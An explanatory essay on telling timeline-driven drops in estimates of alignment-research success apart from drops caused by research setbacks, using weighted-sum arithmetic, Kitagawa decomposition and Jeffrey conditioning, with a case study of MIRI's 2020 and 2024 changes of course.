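# Telling research setbacks from shorter timelines in revised estimates of alignment success

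## What a success estimate contains

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many researchers in the field work within an alignment agenda, a programme with its own methods and definition of success. Researchers on one agenda study the internal activity of a neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI systems) and hope to use it to detect when the network is deceiving its users. Researchers on another look for mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set limits, and would consider their agenda successful once such proofs cover systems that people want to deploy.

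People who run, fund or criticise these agendas sometimes estimate their probability of success, and in several documented cases they later lowered the estimate. A lower estimate can reflect setbacks in the research, but it can also reflect less time to finish it. Someone who comes to expect very powerful AI in 2030 rather than 2045 has reason to lower the figure even if every experiment since their last estimate went well. If the research failed, its money and people should probably go elsewhere, but if only the deadline moved, the same research may still be the best thing available, perhaps in a faster version.

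The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Alignment researchers treat it as a deadline because mistakes get much harder to undo at about that point. A developer can retrain or withdraw a present-day chatbot that misbehaves, but may not get a second attempt with a system that does most of a society's research or can outmanoeuvre its supervisors. An alignment method that is ready two years after the deadline may therefore be too late to serve its purpose, even if the science is excellent.

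The deadline is approximate. Companies need time to adopt a method, so even a result that comes a week before the deadline is probably too late, while a half-finished method may do some good. People can also move the deadline. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a post on his AI newsletter, that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments act together to slow development. A timeline here is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Mowshowitz also warns that people who compare timelines often have different milestones in mind. A common one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and its definitions vary a great deal.

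### The sum over arrival dates

A success estimate is the stated probability that an agenda, or the whole field, succeeds before transformative AI arrives. Since nobody knows the arrival date, the estimate has to be an average. Cut the future into periods. For each period, take the probability that transformative AI arrives in it and multiply by the probability that the agenda succeeds if AI arrives then. The sum of these products is the success estimate:

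$$S=\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

Here *S* is the success estimate, *p_i* is the probability of arrival in period *i*, and *s_i* is the conditional success estimate for that period. The *p_i* make up the timeline and must sum to 1, so the last period must cover all remaining cases, including the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

Suppose a researcher divides the future into two periods, before 2035 and from 2035 on, and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in either. She gives her agenda a 20% chance of success if AI comes early and 60% if it comes late, so her success estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60%, or 40%. If surprising AI progress leads her to raise the chance of early arrival to 75%, the estimate drops to 30%, although her view of the research hasn't changed. If instead her timeline stays the same but disappointing experiments lower her conditional estimates to 10% and 50%, the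 estimate also drops to 30%. A colleague who hears only that it fell from 40% to 30% can't tell whether she changed her timeline or her view of the research.

Few people who give a success estimate state its two ingredients separately. Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have produced something close to a set of conditional estimates, though for existential catastrophe rather than the success of any agenda. In October 2025, their answers to *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) stood at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. The question resolves in January 2125, so hardly any forecaster can expect to see a score, and the exact values deserve little weight.

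A change in when AGI is expected affects the overall estimate only to the extent that the conditional estimates differ between periods. On these figures, moving AGI from the 2030s to the late 2020s adds 22 percentage points of risk, while moving it from the 2070s to the 2050s adds one. The same applies to estimates of success. Someone who thinks that an agenda rests on a mistake will give it the same near-zero chance of success in every period, so news about timelines can't change their estimate.

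### Completion against arrival

The same quantity has a second description that is often easier to think with. An agenda has a completion time: how long it would need to succeed if nothing cut it short. Counted from today, that gives an uncertain completion date *C*. Transformative AI has an uncertain arrival date *T*. The agenda succeeds if completion comes first, so

$$S=P(C<T)$$

The conditional success estimate for arrival in year *t* is the probability that the research is complete by *t*, given that transformative AI arrives in *t*. The condition can be dropped if the completion date and the arrival date are independent. They may not be independent, because AI systems good enough to speed up alignment research would probably also speed up the arrival of transformative AI.

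The conditional estimate rises with *t*, as the research gets more years, and eventually levels off. It may level off below 100%, because some approaches would not work however long people pursued them. Those approaches have no completion date, so *C* is infinite.

Bad research news can change the curve in two ways. Slow progress shifts it to the right, so the agenda reaches the same prospects later. A result that undermines the central idea lowers the level at which the curve flattens out, and extra years would not make up for that. Both changes are agenda-specific updates, meaning changes in the conditional success estimates caused by evidence about the research itself. A timeline update is a change in the success estimate caused only by a change in the expected arrival date, and it leaves the curve unchanged.

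Two central guesses are not enough to estimate an agenda's chance of success. An agenda that will most likely finish in 2040 could still finish in time even if the median arrival date is 2035, provided there is a decent chance that arrival slips into the 2040s or 2050s. The chance that the agenda finishes first depends on the spread of both dates, which a median leaves out.

Metaculus has asked its forecasters which of the dates will come first in a single question, *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The control problem is wider than alignment because, as Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains, it also covers approaches such as constraining what an AI can do. In December 2024, the median forecast among the question's 212 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 4.5%.

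That is about as low as a success estimate gets, but you can learn almost nothing from it about what those forecasters think of the research. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2027 and a solution in 2040 will answer about 1%, and so will someone who thinks no solution exists.

### The separating question

One plain question gets at the difference: "If AI still arrived in the year you used to expect, would your estimate have changed?"

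The question holds the arrival period fixed, so it concerns only the conditional estimate in the sum. A researcher who answers "no" has made a timeline update. If she answers "yes", something other than the date has changed, most obviously her view of the research, though the agenda may also have lost its funding or its best people. Many researchers who answer honestly will say "yes, but by less", and they then have to calculate how much of the drop came from timelines and how much from other changes.

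Estimates made at different times should be compared for the same calendar year of AI's arrival, not the same number of years remaining. Suppose that in 2021 a researcher gave her agenda a 50% chance of success if AI arrived in 2040. By 2026 she has fourteen years left instead of nineteen. That alone is no reason to lower her estimate for 2040, because the original estimate already assumed five years of work by 2026. She should lower it only if those years produced less than she had expected, which is evidence about the research.

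The question is hard to answer from published numbers, and a survey of AI researchers is an example. The research group AI Impacts has run the survey since 2016 and asks, among other things, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042.

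The earlier and later dates both fall inside a single period of the Metaculus series on existential risk, and the risk in that series barely changes between the periods on either side of 2060. If the surveyed researchers thought similarly, the five-year shift within the 2040s would explain little of the doubling in risk. The comparison is loose, because the respondents are different people and an earlier median also moves some probability into the riskier early years. Settling the question would require conditional estimates from the researchers themselves.

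### Avoiding catastrophe is a different event

Most published probabilities in this area estimate how likely a catastrophe is, not how likely a research agenda is to succeed. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, collected forecasts of the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Subtracting such a number from 100% does not give the chance that alignment research works.

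The world could avoid catastrophe in many ways even if a given agenda fails. A rival agenda might succeed, governments might halt development in time, or alignment might turn out to be easier than feared, so ordinary engineering is enough. A catastrophe could also follow even if an agenda delivers everything its researchers promised, because a hurried company might leave the method out or someone might use a perfectly obedient system to do terrible things.

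The two Metaculus questions illustrate how far apart the numbers can be. Forecasters gave a median 1% chance of solving the control problem before weak AGI. They also put the risk of existential catastrophe at 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, which leaves a 50% chance of avoiding one. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts were taken ten months apart and use different milestones. Weak AGI may not be dangerous, and there may be time to solve the problem after it arrives. But a gap of that size makes sense only if the forecasters think people can avoid catastrophe without solving the control problem beforehand.

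When a forecaster raises her estimate of catastrophe because an arms-control treaty failed or a company dropped a safety commitment, she has learned something about governance. Such events don't make any alignment agenda less likely to work unless they also bring the deadline closer.

### Where timeline forecasts stand

Someone who attributes a lower success estimate to the deadline is making a claim about timelines, which readers can partly check against forecasts made at the time. Those forecasts have not all moved in the same direction.

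The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was October 2027 in a reading from 2025. It had moved later, to June 2028, by 20 June 2026, and then earlier, to 3 September 2027, by 26 October 2026, when the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. "Weakly general" AI is well short of transformative AI. For the more demanding "first general AI system", the median moved from July 2032 in the 2025 reading to November 2030 in October 2026. So a researcher who cut her success estimate in June 2026 and cited shorter timelines would have been at odds with the Metaculus median for weakly general AI at the time, though by the autumn the median would have supported her.

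The AI Impacts survey's forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, have only moved earlier. Portfolio gives the dates for a 50% chance of reaching it as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. They came from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues, about a tenth of those invited. The survey's authors think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

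The wording of the question matters at least as much as the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machine intelligence that beats people at every task. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. The date for automating every occupation has also been getting earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, put it at 2116, compared with 2164 a year before. The direction of change looks more trustworthy than any one of the dates.

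Some expert forecasts from 2026 still put AGI decades away. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) about a demanding form of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert's 50% date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the superforecasters' median is 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so taken at face value, the experts' forecasts imply that such a system is more likely than not to be still missing in 2050.

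The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates than the expert panel, though the milestones differ. According to FutureSearch, two of the group's writers moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all the group's writers expected an AI researcher better than any human one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A research agenda that needs fifteen years would probably finish in time on the expert panel's dates but would almost certainly be too late on the AI Futures Project's.

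## Splitting a revision into its parts: a worked calculation

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, published estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in *Forecasting thread* (2022), under the username elifland. He put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% if it arrived in 2025–2030, 55% for 2030–2040, 50% for 2040–2060 and 45% after 2060. He gave the five periods probabilities of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. Multiplying the risk for each period by the period's probability and adding the results gives an overall risk of 50.45%, which leaves a 49.55% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

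Avoiding catastrophe is a broader outcome than the success of a research agenda, but the arithmetic is the same. Lifland called his answer exploratory and said he had translated his intuitions into numbers "very roughly", so the decimals are there only to make the sums easier to check. He didn't define AGI, and one reader asked which definition he had in mind.

This step keeps all five conditional figures and brings the dates forward. The new weights, which are invented, are 50% for 2025–2030, 30% for 2030–2040, 12% for 2040–2060 and 8% for the years after 2060. The period before 2025 gets no weight because it is over. This is a drastic change, which raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 9% to 50%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops by less than six percentage points, to 43.9%.

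| AGI arrives | Lifland's 2022 weights | Earlier dates (invented) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe (Lifland) | Success of a slow agenda (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 12% | 50% | 40% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 8% | 55% | 50% |
| **Overall, 2022 weights** | | | **49.55%** | **33.4%** |
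| **Overall, earlier dates** | | | **43.9%** | **14.3%** |

Even the most extreme change of dates would not lower the estimate much further. A weighted average can't fall below its lowest input, and the lowest figure for any period that hasn't passed is 40%. If Lifland became certain that AGI would arrive before 2030, his estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 40%, about ten points below where it started. So if someone who held these estimates in 2022 now says 30%, at least ten points of the fall must come from changed conditional estimates, whatever their new timeline.

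Lifland's reasons partly explain why his curve is so flat. He divided his roughly 50% chance of a good outcome among three routes. In 10% of all cases, alignment is fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough, so the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve the problem mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs. He thought extra years would help most here, although later arrival might also leave less time with strong systems. In the remaining 20%, coordination or government action slows development and gives the technical work more time. He wasn't sure whether later dates would help at all in these cases, because they might bring more warning shots but also leading developers with no interest in alignment. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

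### Lifland's later dates

The table dates from 2022, and Lifland now expects AGI much sooner. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, his 2022 weights imply a median of about 2050. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), his median was 2035 or perhaps 2034 for AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task. His median was about 2032 for an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using it. He put the 20th percentile for that milestone at about the end of 2027 and the 75th in the late 2030s or around 2040.

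He seems to have given these figures well before the interview appeared. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the automated-coder median for Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

The choice among these dates changes the result of the 2022 table surprisingly little. Weights of 25%, 45%, 15% and 15% for the four remaining periods roughly fit what Lifland said in the interview, and they give a 46% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 puts nearly all the weight before 2030, the result approaches 40%. His change of dates over four years therefore accounts for a loss of roughly four to ten points. If he now gave a figure outside the range of 40% to 46%, his conditional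 estimates must have changed too.

When turning published forecasts into weights, subtracting one milestone's median from the next doesn't necessarily give the median time between them. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and for AGI are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events is only 1.25 years, because both distributions have long tails. Forecasters can also change the event they are forecasting. In its August update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of its writers had assumed this all along, but its supplementary materials had implied otherwise. A clarification like this can change the published weights even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

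### An agenda that needs time

Kokotajlo, who later led the group's *AI 2027* scenario, gave estimates that vary more with the arrival date than Lifland's. He answered the same five questions with risks of 95%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 50%. Combined with Lifland's 2022 weights, those answers give a 39% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The earlier dates in the table reduce it to 22.5%, and certainty of arrival in 2025–2030 would reduce it to 10%. The same shift in dates lowers the chance by almost three times as many points as it does with Lifland's conditional estimates.

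A single research agenda can have an even steeper curve, because it has only one route to success. The invented agenda in the last column of the table has a long stretch of basic research ahead. Its researchers think it has almost no chance of finishing by 2030 and a 15% chance if AGI arrives in the 2030s. They give it only a 50% chance even if AGI arrives after 2060, since the central idea may be wrong.

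With Lifland's 2022 weights, this agenda has a success estimate of 33.4%. The estimate falls to 14.3% with the earlier dates. Most of the drop comes from the row for arrival after 2060, which used to contribute 19 points and now contributes four. The estimate fell by more than half without any news about the research, which should matter to anyone deciding whether to keep funding it.

The lower bound was informative for Lifland's table but is nearly useless here. The lowest conditional estimate for a period still open is 2%, so a change of dates alone could in principle lower the agenda's success estimate from 33.4% to 2%. A large fall in a slow agenda's estimate is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong with it, though the same fall would be strong evidence for an agenda with a flat curve.

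### When the research news is bad as well

Now suppose the slow agenda's dates move as before and its experiments also give disappointing results. The researchers lower their conditional estimates to 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 40%. With the new dates, the success estimate is 10.3%, a total fall of 23.1 points. How many of those points come from the change in dates?

The obvious method is to make one change at a time, but the result depends on the order, and both orders are equally legitimate. Changing the dates first lowers the estimate by 19.1 points, to 14.3%, and the lower conditional estimates then take off another 4.0. Putting in the lower conditional estimates first, with the 2022 weights, lowers the estimate by 7.8 points, to 25.6%, and the new dates then take off another 15.3. The total fall is the same either way, but the research accounts for about a sixth of it in the first order and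 a third in the second.

The algebra for a single period explains the discrepancy. Write *p* and *s* for the old weight and conditional estimate, and *p′* and *s′* for the new ones. Then

$$p'_i s'_i-p_i s_i=(p'_i-p_i)\,s_i+(s'_i-s_i)\,p_i+(p'_i-p_i)(s'_i-s_i)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of changing only the weight, and the middle term is the effect of changing only the conditional estimate. The last term is the interaction, which is there only because both changed.

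You can picture the row for arrival after 2060 as a rectangle 38 wide and 50 high. The new dates cut 30 off the width, and the bad results cut 10 off the height. If you measure both cuts on the original rectangle, you count the corner where they overlap twice. That corner is 30 wide and 10 high, which is three percentage points. Over all five periods, the overlap comes to 3.8 points. It is large because the experiments lowered the agenda's chances of success most in the later periods, which the new timeline makes unlikely.

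Subtracting in sequence gives the whole overlap to whichever change comes first. An even split avoids having to choose. Adding half of the interaction to each of the other terms and summing over the periods gives

$$S'-S=\sum_i (p'_i-p_i)\,\frac{s_i+s'_i}{2}+\sum_i (s'_i-s_i)\,\frac{p_i+p'_i}{2}$$

The date part is the change in weights times the average conditional estimates, and the research part is the change in conditional estimates times the average weights. The two parts add up exactly to the total revision. For the slow agenda, the date part is −17.2 points and the research part is −5.9 points, about a quarter of the fall.

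| Method | Dates | Research | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates first, then research | −19.1 | −4.0 | none |
| Research first, then dates | −15.3 | −7.8 | none |
| Both measured from the old figures | −19.1 | −7.8 | +3.8 |
| Averages | −17.2 | −5.9 | none |

Demographers have used this formula since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published it to explain differences between populations' overall rates. A country's death rate, for instance, is the sum over age groups of each group's share of the population times its death rate. The overall rate can rise because people of a given age die more often or because more of the population is old. Here, arrival periods replace age groups, and conditional success replaces each group's death rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, explain that Kitagawa offered both the version with averages and one with a separate interaction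 term. They also point out that her method needs only the rates and proportions, not data on individuals. For a success estimate, that means two tables of these numbers, from before and after the revision.

Kitagawa justified the even split by arguing that changes in rates and changes in composition are seldom independent, and that since both change over the period, the average is the logical weight. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, goes further, arguing that sharing out the interaction doesn't alter the relative importance of the factors. His example is the American birth rate, which fell by 3.536 births per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the baseline for both calculations, changes in birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's make-up for 0.620.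 Together these exceed the actual fall by 0.024, so averaging takes 0.012 off each.

Das Gupta's claim is convincing for the birth rate, where the interaction is less than 1% of the change. For the slow agenda, the interaction is 16% of the change, and the choice of method can nearly double the share of the fall attributed to the research. With revisions this large, it is sensible to report both the averaged result, here 5.9 points for the research, and the range from the two orders, 4.0 to 7.8 points.

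An estimate from the middle of the period can narrow the range. If the researchers had published a table after the experiments failed but before they changed their dates, readers would know that the failed experiments lowered the estimate by 7.8 points and the new dates lowered it by the other 15.3. Readers wouldn't need to average, because the record would show which change came first.

The formula's result also depends on the length of the periods in the table. Suppose the slow agenda's 15% for the 2030s is an average of 8% for the first half of the decade and 22% for the second, with arrival equally likely in either. If new evidence makes arrival four times as likely in the first half as in the second, the figure for the decade drops to 10.8%. The formula would attribute that drop to bad news about the research, although only the expected dates have changed. The periods therefore need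 to be short where the conditional estimates rise steeply.

Even with short periods, the second sum measures only how much the conditional estimates changed, not why. Das Gupta warns in his discussion of birth rates that an "effect" in this kind of analysis is an association, and that hidden forces may be responsible for it. The 5.9 points count as an agenda-specific update only if the researchers lowered their figures because of evidence about the research. The formula would give the same number if they had lowered them because the agenda lost its funding.

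### The same split in Bayesian terms

Philosophers who study how people should revise their beliefs arrived at a similar distinction. Under the simplest Bayesian rule, conditioning, someone who learns for certain that *E* is true changes their probability for any claim *H* to their old probability for *H* given *E*. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey set out two conditions for using this rule. The person must now be certain of *E*, and their probability for every other claim given *E* must not have changed.

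AGI had not arrived by the end of 2024, so anyone using Lifland's table could condition on this by removing the first row and scaling up the other weights in proportion. That raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 49.55% to 49.7%. If 2030 also passes without AGI, the same operation raises it to 50.5%. Success estimates should rise slightly whenever an early period passes without AGI.

News about timelines usually makes some periods more likely and others less likely without ruling any of them out. Conditioning can't handle that, because there is no *E* that the person has come to believe fully. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, which other philosophers named Jeffrey conditioning. Let *E_i* be a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, let *P* be the old probabilities and *P′* the new ones. Then for any claim *A*,

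$$P'(A)=\sum_i P'(E_i)\,P(A\mid E_i)$$

The right side of the formula combines the new weights with the old conditional probabilities. The rule is correct only if *P′(A | E_i)* equals *P(A | E_i)* for every *i*, a condition called rigidity. When the *E_i* are arrival periods and *A* is the success of an agenda, the formula is the calculation that lowered the slow agenda's probability of success from 33.4% to 14.3%, so a pure timeline update is a Jeffrey update on the arrival date.

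Rigidity is a substantial assumption. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, tried to derive the rules of Bayesian belief from the single requirement that people make their beliefs as accurate as possible. They found that Jeffrey conditioning violates this requirement unless one assumes rigidity separately, and they describe a different rule for cases without it. So a researcher who says that only her timeline has changed is claiming that every conditional estimate in her table has stayed the same. This can be false if, for example, an impressive new AI model shortens her timeline and also changes her opinion of the methods she works on.

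In the example with disappointing experiments, rigidity fails in four of the five periods, so Jeffrey's rule covers only the first step of the revision, the 19.1 points that come from applying the new dates to the old conditional estimates. The averaged formula attributes 17.2 points to the dates because it assigns half of the overlap to the research. The two figures are compatible, since Jeffrey's rule gives the effect of the new dates on someone whose view of the research hasn't changed, while the averaged formula divides up a revision in which both the dates and that view have changed.

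Rigidity also shows a gap in the separating question, whether the estimate would have changed if AI still arrived in the year the researcher used to expect, because the question tests only one period. A researcher who used to expect AI in 2050 may truthfully answer "no" even though she has lost faith in a shortcut that could only have mattered if AI came by 2030. If she now expects AI by 2030, the question leaves out the period that counts most in her estimate. She should answer the question for the new date as well as the old one.

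## MIRI in 2020 and 2024: a failed programme, then a field out of time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on alignment research and now campaigns for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. Its leaders lost confidence in alignment research in two stages. In December 2020 they gave up on what had been their largest research programme, and in January 2024 they announced that the whole field would very probably be too late. They explained both decisions but gave no success estimates, so nobody can split these revisions into percentage points. But MIRI has regularly published its plans and results since 2017, so readers can compare its leaders' expectations with the results.

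### The research directions of 2017

Before 2017 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical agenda about how reasoning systems work in principle. Its questions include how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved, and how it should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. MIRI then added projects that relied much more on programming and experiments, which made 2017 "a big transitional year", according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

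*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes three themes in the new work. Nate Soares was then MIRI's executive director, and some of the ideas were his own. The most ambitious theme was the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. In gradient descent, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in the direction that reduces its errors. The method works for many kinds of task, but it leaves developers with a network whose reasoning they can't easily follow. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose products people could understand and steer from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking they could make very transparent, and they experimented with alignment problems deeper than any people had put into software before.

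Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can handle using concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He believed researchers could clear up some confusions only after clearing up others. If so, a larger team could speed up the work only to a point.

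MIRI's staff had already shortened their timelines before most of this work began. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. The staff still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would develop AGI by 2035.

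So Soares already knew that estimated timelines had shortened when he assessed the new research in November 2018, but he still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion, and pass on what it had learned, before anyone built AGI. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to fail soon, and that some hoped it might eventually let them tackle all the basic alignment problems. These were hopes more than predictions, since MIRI (2017) had warned its donors that most things people try in an exploratory push don't work.

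Soares made a firmer prediction a year later. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) quoted his view that progress that year had been steady but slower than expected. He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. Still, he thought the work was on a productive track and expected results that would excite him more "before too long".

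Soares predicted MIRI's progress in five areas of its public research on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and MIRI later published grades for the actual progress. Over 2015 and 2016, five of the ten grades matched his predictions, two were higher and three were lower. These scores did not cover the new programme, and MIRI kept most of that programme's results private. It feared that some results might help others build more powerful AI, and its researchers found that they thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to judge the work. Outsiders therefore depend almost entirely on MIRI's own account of why the programme failed.

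### What "largely failed" meant

MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was changing course. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't claim that the idea was wrong or that further work on it was pointless, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project.

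He was unsure why it had failed and gave three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried out the work, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. None of these depends on when AGI arrives. Poor execution or a difficult domain might only delay success, while a flawed theory could rule it out however late AGI came. Soares and many of his colleagues kept some hope in the theory, so they had not settled on that last explanation. They presumably still gave the approach some chance if AGI came late.

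Soares then gave a reason that does involve the date. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because of a sense of "moving too slowly, given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and given how difficult they thought alignment was. This does not seem to be a timeline update. Soares had already complained in 2019 that the work was slower than expected, and he was now judging its pace against the time left before AGI.

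A simple formula helps to separate these complaints. Suppose a programme has an amount of work *W* left, gets through *v* of it each year, and has *D* years until AGI. It finishes in time if

$$v>\frac{W}{D}$$

The right side is the pace the programme needs. In an invented example, researchers have 10 units of work left, expect to complete one unit a year and expect AGI in 20 years. They need to complete only half a unit a year, so their expected pace is twice what they need. If they then find that they complete only 0.3 units a year, they are too slow, and they have learned this from their research alone. They are also too slow if the problem turns out to contain 30 units of work, because the pace they need rises to 1.5 units a year.

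But suppose they complete one unit a year, exactly as planned, and new AI models convince them that AGI is only 8 years away. They now need 1.25 units a year, so they are too slow although nothing has gone wrong with the research. If they instead completed 0.7 units a year, they would be behind schedule but would still finish more than five years before the original deadline.

Only a change in *D* that comes from new evidence about AI is a timeline update. Soares mentioned the pace, the difficulty and the deadline together, but he didn't report that the deadline had moved. MIRI did report a slower pace than it had predicted, saying in its newsletter that it was scaling back because of "less concrete progress than we expected". Soares might have carried on if he'd had a century, but he hadn't thought he had one in 2018 either, when he was hopeful.

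Soares and Yudkowsky would almost certainly have changed their view of the programme even if they had still expected AGI in the same year as they did in 2018. Much of their lost hope clearly came from the research itself. Soares had been disappointed in 2019, had predicted better results, and then didn't get them. Their timelines may also have shortened between 2018 and 2020, which would explain some of the lost hope, but Soares gave no dates that would settle this.

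Two disappointing years are still limited evidence about conceptual research. Soares had written in 2019 that years can pass between sizeable results and that rapid progress sometimes follows. An engineering team learns more about its prospects from two years of missed targets than theorists learn from two years without a breakthrough. This may be one reason he kept some hope in the theory.

### The January 2024 update

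Three years later, MIRI (2024) made the much broader claim that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It listed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, among the developments that had changed its strategy. MIRI already had short timelines, but it called the models "a further pessimistic update for some of us".

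In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, using the definition from a Metaculus question. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most expected AGI in under ten years, but one answered 52. MIRI didn't publish the number of respondents, but if there were ten, leaving out the 52 would lower the mean to 10.4 years. In 2017 the staff had thought it fairly likely that AGI would not exist by 2035, so their dates had probably moved earlier, though the people and the question were somewhat different.

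MIRI's more detailed reasons for its 2024 announcement don't fit the description of a timeline update well, although the poll and the new models make it look like one. For some staff, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it more plausible that humanity could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. This concerns what kind of AGI will arrive as well as when. Soares had argued in 2018 that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice. On his view, if AGI comes from familiar methods, alignment is harder even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2040. The new models therefore changed the conditional estimates as well as the dates, which violates the rigidity condition that a pure timeline update must meet.

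MIRI's pessimism about the field is also older than these models. Its research leaders were already "quite pessimistic" about most other groups' proposals in December 2020. In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In its 2024 update, MIRI said it was alarmed primarily because people understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems. It thought that most of the field was working on topics beside the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Anyone who believes this will expect little from ten more years of the same work. GPT-4 may have lowered MIRI's confidence in the field further, but that confidence was already low.

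Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. This claim, made in a footnote, is the one that depends least on when AGI arrives. They would rather people first enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. If they are right, moving AGI from 2032 to 2050 would help mainly if people used the extra years for enhancement.

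Others at MIRI had different levels of hope, according to the same footnote. The main text is closer to a timeline argument, with MIRI explaining that it had become more pessimistic that technical research would produce results in time unless policy gave the field more time. MIRI as an organisation thus seems to have thought that success would be more likely if advanced AI arrived later, while its two best-known researchers thought a later arrival would make little difference unless people became smarter.

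### Disagreement inside and outside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the move away from research in another footnote. She supported a short-term push for effective regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for empirical work, which could, for example, help regulators write safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years. She disagreed about what MIRI was good at but didn't dispute its timelines.

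Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where MIRI also posted the update, questioned MIRI's view of the research more directly. One thought people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. Ten years is close to the median in MIRI's poll, so this reader could accept MIRI's deadline and still disagree about how long the research would take. By the reader's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein abandoned that idea.

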